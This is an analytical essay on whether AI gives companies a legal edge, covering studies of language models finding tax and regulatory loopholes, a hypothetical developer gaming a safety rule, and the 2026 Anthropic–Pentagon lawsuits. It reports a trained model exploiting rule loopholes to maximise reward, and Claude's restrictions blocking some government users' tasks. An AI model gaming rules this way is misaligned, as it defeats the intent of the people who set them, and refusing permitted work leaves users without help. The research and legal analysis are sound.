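The security technologist Bruce Schneier has written since 2021 about AI that finds loopholes in law. *Hacking the Tax Code* compares a loophole to a flaw in software, which tax lawyers look for as hackers look for bugs. Some loopholes are mistakes, while others are deliberate, such as the special break for oil and gas investment partnerships in the 2017 US tax law. Schneier asks what would happen if someone gave an AI the whole tax code and told it to find every way to pay less. He argues that governments can't fix tax law nearly as quickly as companies fix software.

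Schneier (2021) argued in *When AIs Start Hacking* that ambiguity protects most human institutions from AI hacking for now, because an AI can't easily tell whether a trick has worked. Chess, by contrast, is easy for an AI to practise because the rules and the winner are clear. He thought the tax code was more exposed than most institutions because so much of it is precise.

Two experiments since then support part of this argument. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, built a test from 36 known US tax strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to write up and verify. OpenAI's o1-preview produced what appears to be a new strategy that works, though no model did this consistently. When the researchers changed one step in each strategy so that it would clearly fail, three leading models still called 12 to 20 of the 36 viable. A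 company that relied on these models would have received a lot of bad advice, though newer models would probably do better.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules and removed the fixes that had later closed known loopholes. They trained a small open-weight model to get the best score it could under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Another AI simulated the result of each plan. The trained model found the loopholes that 61 percent of the fixes had closed. For airline tickets, a single plan used the loopholes closed by nine of the ten fixes, including booking a cheaper connecting flight and getting off at the connection.

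The result is less surprising because people had already documented these loopholes, and the model may have read about them. The untrained model found 54 percent of them across many sampled plans. About 13 percent of the trained model's distinct strategies matched no known fix, but an expert would have to check whether they would work in practice.

### Text that nobody opposes at first

Loopholes and drafted text are the best candidates for a lasting gain because the arms-race argument does not fully apply to them. In a lawsuit, the agency can answer a strong brief with one of its own, but no opponent is responding when Corvane's AI searches the sixty-day rule for gaps. Curl and colleagues make a similar exception for estate planning, where a client can benefit from better work without beating another lawyer. Corvane could also write a definition that favors it and persuade a member of Congress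 to add the definition to a long bill shortly before the vote, when few people have time to read it.

But an opponent usually appears later. Corvane's text stays the same while everyone's AI improves, so an auditor in 2029 can examine a clause from 2027 using AI that is two years more advanced. Rivals and campaign groups can also comment on proposed regulations before they take effect. And Corvane may reveal a loophole by using it. Suppose the sixty-day wait applies only to a "public release", and Corvane opens a "preview" to anyone who clicks a button to become a tester. The agency would hear about it on the first day, and rivals could copy the idea within weeks. The whole industry would escape the rule, but Corvane would gain little over its competitors.

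A tax strategy is easier to hide. Blair-Stanek and colleagues explain that taxpayers can often avoid penalties by disclosing a strategy with a reasonable legal basis, even if a court would reject it. Those taxpayers hope that nobody will audit them. Most of the strategies in the test came from the US tax authority's official list of known transactions, so the authority does catch some strategies eventually.

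### Finding a loophole and closing it

Government lawyers could run the same search. Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggest that tax agencies could use AI to find tax-avoidance strategies and shut them down, and Liu and colleagues propose testing rules this way before they take effect. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype built to help lawmakers test rules this way. If the Model Safety Office reviewed the sixty-day rule with AI six months behind Corvane's, it would miss some gaps, so it should repeat the review once it has a newer model.

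However, AI reviewers can miss loopholes. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to judge its own strategies, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative. They also had an AI write a fix for each loophole the model used. Over 100 rounds on five sets of rules, the model kept finding new ones, often because a fix banned the wording of the last trick but still allowed its basic method.

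Even a perfect search for loopholes would not close them by itself. In its summary of Schneier's work, Harvard's Belfer Center says that testing a new tax law would bring its loopholes into the debate, but lawmakers might leave them in. The Center also warns of a dangerous transition, in which AI can search old laws that nobody tested for loopholes.

American drug law shows how long it can take to close legal loopholes. Under the Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, a company that sues over a patent can delay approval of a cheaper generic drug for up to 30 months. Some companies got several delays in a row until Congress limited them to one per generic application in 2003. Others paid generic makers to stay out of the market, and the Supreme Court opened those deals to antitrust challenges only in 2013. Bills against "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly different version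 before the generic arrives, had not passed by 2026. Regulators had known about these tactics for years, so better AI would not have removed the main obstacle, which was getting lawmakers to act.

The time it takes to fix a law can matter more than the lead itself. Suppose a tax loophole saves Corvane $10 million a month. The tax authority's AI finds it after six months, and Congress takes another two years to close it, so Corvane saves $300 million. If the authority had found the loophole on the first day, Corvane would still have saved $240 million while Congress acted, so the lead accounts for only a fifth of the gain.

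Schneier's larger worry, in *The Age of AI Hacking Is Closer Than You Think*, is that no government could quickly deal with hundreds of new tax loopholes at once. If an AI found 200 and Congress closed ten a year, the last would stay open for 20 years. But courts can stop some tax strategies without a new law. Since 2010, the US tax code has included a general test under which a transaction must have a real economic effect and a substantial purpose besides saving tax. A judge can use that test against a strategy nobody foresaw. Broad standards like this are harder to exploit than precise rules, but they make it harder for honest companies to know what the law requires.

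### Whether early wins pay for later ones

Corvane might also use each win to get the next. An injunction could let it sell a model two months earlier, and the extra revenue could pay for lawyers, lobbying and computing power. If the computing power made its AI better, the lead would last longer and bring more wins.

Extra money for lawyers would probably help Corvane very little. In the contest model, once a party has enough money, its spending depends on the stakes and the odds, and a frontier developer can already afford all the lawyers it wants for a case about one rule. A startup in a dispute with a larger rival might gain much more from an early settlement, because it could then afford to fight the next case.

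Extra time could matter more. Suppose the wins from a six-month lead extend it by half, or three months. Those three months bring wins that add another month and a half, and so on. If each extension is a fixed fraction f of the one before, then:

total lead in months = 6 ÷ (1 − f)

The total lead is 8 months if each month of lead wins another quarter of a month (f = 0.25), and 12 months if it wins another half (f = 0.5). The lead would grow without limit only if f reached 1. Nobody has measured f for an AI developer. It is probably well below 1 for legal wins, because a company's research quality and number of chips affect its lead far more than two months of extra sales do.

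The wins would also have to come while Corvane still has its lead. In the two-year case, Corvane gets its final judgment 18 months after the agency has caught up, too late to extend the lead that helped it win. Only faster gains, such as injunctions, settlements and loopholes, could come soon enough, and the other side can limit or reverse most of these. An appeals court can suspend an injunction within days, and a settlement needs the other side's consent. Loopholes can last longer, but a company that keeps using them in public gives lawmakers a reason to write a broader rule.

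## AI developers in court against governments

In March 2026 Anthropic sued the US government in two courts on the same day. It won in California and lost in Washington. These cases are the closest real example so far of a frontier developer fighting a government over control of its AI.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance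 law was written without AI in mind. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, and Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also told his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

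Hegseth formally made that designation on 3 March under two laws. The table compares them, using the California judgment and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 2010 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
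| Where Anthropic challenged it | A federal trial court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court Congress allows to review it |

The 2018 law is rarely used, and the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Anthropic had to sue twice because neither court could review both designations.

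| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Anthropic sued |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce their bans | – |
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic under both laws | – |
| 5 or 6 March | The Pentagon orders staff to remove Claude within 180 days | – |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in both courts | 0 |
| 26 March | The California court blocks both bans and the 2010-law designation | 17 |
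| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the 2018-law designation | 30 |
| 27 August | The California court gives judgment for Anthropic | 171 |
| 1 or 2 September | The 180 days run out | 176 or 177 |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules 2–1 for the government | 200 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 218 |

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Her main evidence was officials' own writing. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, had written the four-page memo justifying the designation, in which he argued that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

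The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin disagreed, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years. In that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance and recorded no concern about its supply chain. The day after the designation, Michael also emailed Anthropic about the contract to say, "I think we are very close here."

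Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have told him that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon is running it. The government later dropped this argument and said instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

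She held that Congress wrote the 2010 law to address secret sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly disagreed about a contract. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the only assessment came from Michael. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

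Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies on some claims because they had not been involved or had taken no final action.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the government can't end judicial review just by invoking national security. But he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful uses. This is the best argument against her ruling. It depends only on commanders needing to know in advance what their tools will do, not on Anthropic being a saboteur.

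### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the 2018-law designation while the case ran. The court refused on 8 April. It called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and, without deciding them, compared the harm to each side. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but they described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and thought it mattered less than forcing the military to keep an unwanted AI supplier during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

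In the September opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The company and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation overseas. The majority concluded that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

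The judges rejected both of Anthropic's constitutional claims. On due process, they found that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

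Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The wording of the 2018 law gives that objection some support. It lists sabotage and malicious functions, which are hostile acts, before "otherwise manipulate", and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those before it. Read that way, the phrase doesn't obviously cover a company that states its limits openly in a contract.

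The best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate", which are broader than "adversary" and "subvert" in the 2010 law. At the hearing, Katsas and Rao also stressed that Claude is unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the same is true of every large language model, including those from Anthropic's competitors. Frazier (2026) criticises the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

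The two courts drew opposite conclusions from some of the same events. Lin found that the disagreement over the overseas operation consisted of one comment from an Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and that Amodei had confirmed the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the disagreement as a reason for the Pentagon to doubt Claude. Lin also discussed Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

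*In re Donald J. Trump* (2026) lists eleven active D.C. Circuit judges in June, and a majority of those taking part must vote to rehear a case. If all eleven vote and the three panel judges keep their positions, Anthropic needs five of the other eight. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and Morse chose the cases because the government lost. Anthropic's request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Even if the court grants it, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude unless the judges also suspend the designation.

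### Why one win was not enough

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more deference than Lin did, though both courts said they owed it some. Courts defer when they accept a government's judgment within limits, and they defer most on national security. Lin quoted *Holder*, the precedent the AI mishandled in Ho and Martin's mock hearing, for the principle that national security does not excuse judges from doing their job. In April the D.C. Circuit cited *Trump v. Hawaii*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a presidential travel ban, and wrote that it does "not lightly override" the Pentagon on such matters.

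Deference makes a lead in legal AI less valuable. Suppose Anthropic would have an even chance if judges decided for themselves whether Claude was dangerous, but only a 20 percent chance if they asked whether the Pentagon had a reasonable basis for thinking so. In the contest model, Anthropic's lawyers would need to be four times as effective as the government's to restore even odds if r is 1, and about a hundred times as effective if r is 0.3. Deference probably also lowers r, since a better argument matters less to a judge who only checks for a reasonable basis.

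The 2018 law also limited the effect of the Pentagon's loss in California. Judge Lin could cancel the designation made under the 2010 law but not the one made under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to win both cases to remove both designations.

Even two wins would not have made the Pentagon use Claude, because no court was going to order the military to keep a particular AI model. Anthropic was suing for its reputation and its right to compete for government work, which a court can protect. Lin's injunction expressly allowed the Pentagon to move to other suppliers by lawful means. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many to choose from, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on the day he cut ties.

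The timing of the removal order strongly favoured the Pentagon. The California court dates the order to 5 March and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to 6 March, so the 180-day removal period ended on 1 or 2 September. Lin gave her judgment less than a week before that deadline, and the D.C. Circuit ruled more than three weeks after it. If the Pentagon kept to its schedule, it had already removed Claude by the time the D.C. Circuit decided whether it could. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days, which is less than the median of about ten months for a federal appeal but longer than the removal period.

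### What Anthropic stopped in 27 days

Anthropic's win in California was still large. Seventeen days after suing, and 27 days after the measures were announced, it got an order blocking the president's directive and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension, so the order stayed in force until Lin's final judgment five months later. Metz reported in April, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, that the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic would continue while the California order blocked the wider ban.

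The blocked measures were probably more dangerous to Anthropic than the designation that survived. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the bans and the designation could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The surviving designation applies only to work for the Pentagon, and the D.C. Circuit noted in April that contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

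The win depended mostly on the merits. Just Security explained that Hegseth's statements went much further than the law allowed, and the government's lawyers later stopped defending his contractor ban. Good lawyers can win a case like that without superhuman AI. The case is also a warning to a government facing a company with better lawyers, because officials who post their motives on social media can lose where careful officials might have won.

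But contractors may avoid Anthropic anyway. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, describes similar uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes any US company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

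Having a model the government wanted may have helped Anthropic as much as its lawyers did. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos by about mid-April, within days of the D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the exclusion. If so, part of the Pentagon was making an exception for a useful model.

### Other cases against developers

Frontier developers have also paid or faced claims unrelated to national security. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that a court gave final approval in July 2026 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of claims over pirated books, which were brought by private authors rather than a government. In June 2025, two California judges had found that training AI on books was fair use, a defence to copyright claims, although one added that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic,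 which has some of the best AI in the world, therefore won part of the legal argument but still chose to pay to settle the rest.

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

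In these suits OpenAI has to win every case, which is the reverse of the worry that a company needs to beat its regulator only once. If it had an 80 percent chance of winning each of the nine state cases and the cases were independent, its chance of winning all nine would be only 13 percent. But the cases are similar, so an early win for either side would probably help that side in the others.

### Why these cases can't measure an AI edge

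There is no evidence that AI decided either case, so Anthropic's record is not a reliable measure of its AI. Human lawyers argued both sides in the D.C. Circuit. The law firm WilmerHale filed Anthropic's (2026) opening brief, and Justice Department lawyers appeared for the government. Both teams could use similar public models, and nobody has reported that Anthropic's lawyers had an unreleased one.

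The court's rules also limited how much either side could gain from faster drafting. Anthropic's main brief had 12,890 words and the government's had 12,966, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court gave each side 15 minutes at the hearing. Anthropic lost even though it had fifteen outside briefs supporting it, from groups such as former military leaders, civil liberties organisations and employees of its competitors, while the government had one.

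The split result shows how much factors other than AI matter. The same company made similar arguments about the same events within a few months, and any advantage in AI was probably about the same in both courts. The two cases differed in the laws, the judges and the amount of deference.

Measuring an AI edge would take many more cases. In the contest model with r at 1, a twofold advantage raises a litigant's chance of winning an even case from 50 to 67 percent. To detect an effect of that size reliably, researchers would need about 140 cases with the AI lead and 140 without it. They would also have to assign the lead at random, or find a close substitute for random assignment, as Anderson and Heaton did in Philadelphia. Otherwise, the difference in wins would also reflect which cases companies choose to fight.

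### What a government can do after it loses

A government that loses in court usually appeals. The government appealed Lin's injunction within a week, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. But an appeal doesn't automatically suspend a court's order, so the government normally has to obey it until the appeal is decided. Appealing also risks a worse defeat, because a loss in the Ninth Circuit would set a precedent, which Lin's ruling does not.

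A government can also rely on a different power, as the Pentagon did in advance by using both laws on the same day. But each law has its own conditions, and the 2018 law requires a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. A new measure soon after a defeat may also look like retaliation, and if the first measure broke the Constitution, a new one under a different statute may break it too.

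If the loss was about what a statute means, Congress can change the statute. It could make the 2010 law much broader by replacing "an adversary" with "any person", the wording it chose in 2018. But Congress would have to agree on a bill, which the president would normally need to sign. No ordinary statute can override a ruling on free speech.

Sometimes a court finds a mistake in a government's decision but leaves the decision in force. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Hesai a "Chinese military company" without giving it a fair chance to respond. The court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the label in place. Lin refused to leave Anthropic's designation in place, because the errors she found went beyond procedure and the government had not shown that cancelling it would cause harm.

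Stopping purchases is faster than any of these, and it worked for the Pentagon because other companies could supply similar AI. If one developer were far ahead of the rest, the government would lose much more by dropping it. A government also can't lawfully drop a supplier just to punish its speech. And stopping purchases is of little use when the government regulates a developer but doesn't buy from it. The Model Safety Office buys nothing from Corvane, so it can't enforce the sixty-day rule by cancelling a contract.

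A government can also act while the courts are deciding. The Trump administration fired 600 contractors at Voice of America, a government-funded broadcaster, while the full D.C. Circuit was considering a dispute over the broadcaster's future, according to Lawfare. A panel had already suspended the relevant part of an injunction, so the firings did not openly defy a court order. But the full D.C. Circuit can undo such a ruling, as it did in a case about staff cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB*.

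If officials disobey an order in force, a judge can hold them in contempt and fine or even jail them. US marshals would enforce those penalties, but they work for the Justice Department, so the threat depends partly on the executive's willingness to obey the courts. Delay is most useful to a government that controls the thing in dispute, as the Pentagon controlled its own computers. It would help the Model Safety Office much less, because if a court set aside the sixty-day rule, Corvane could release its model that afternoon.
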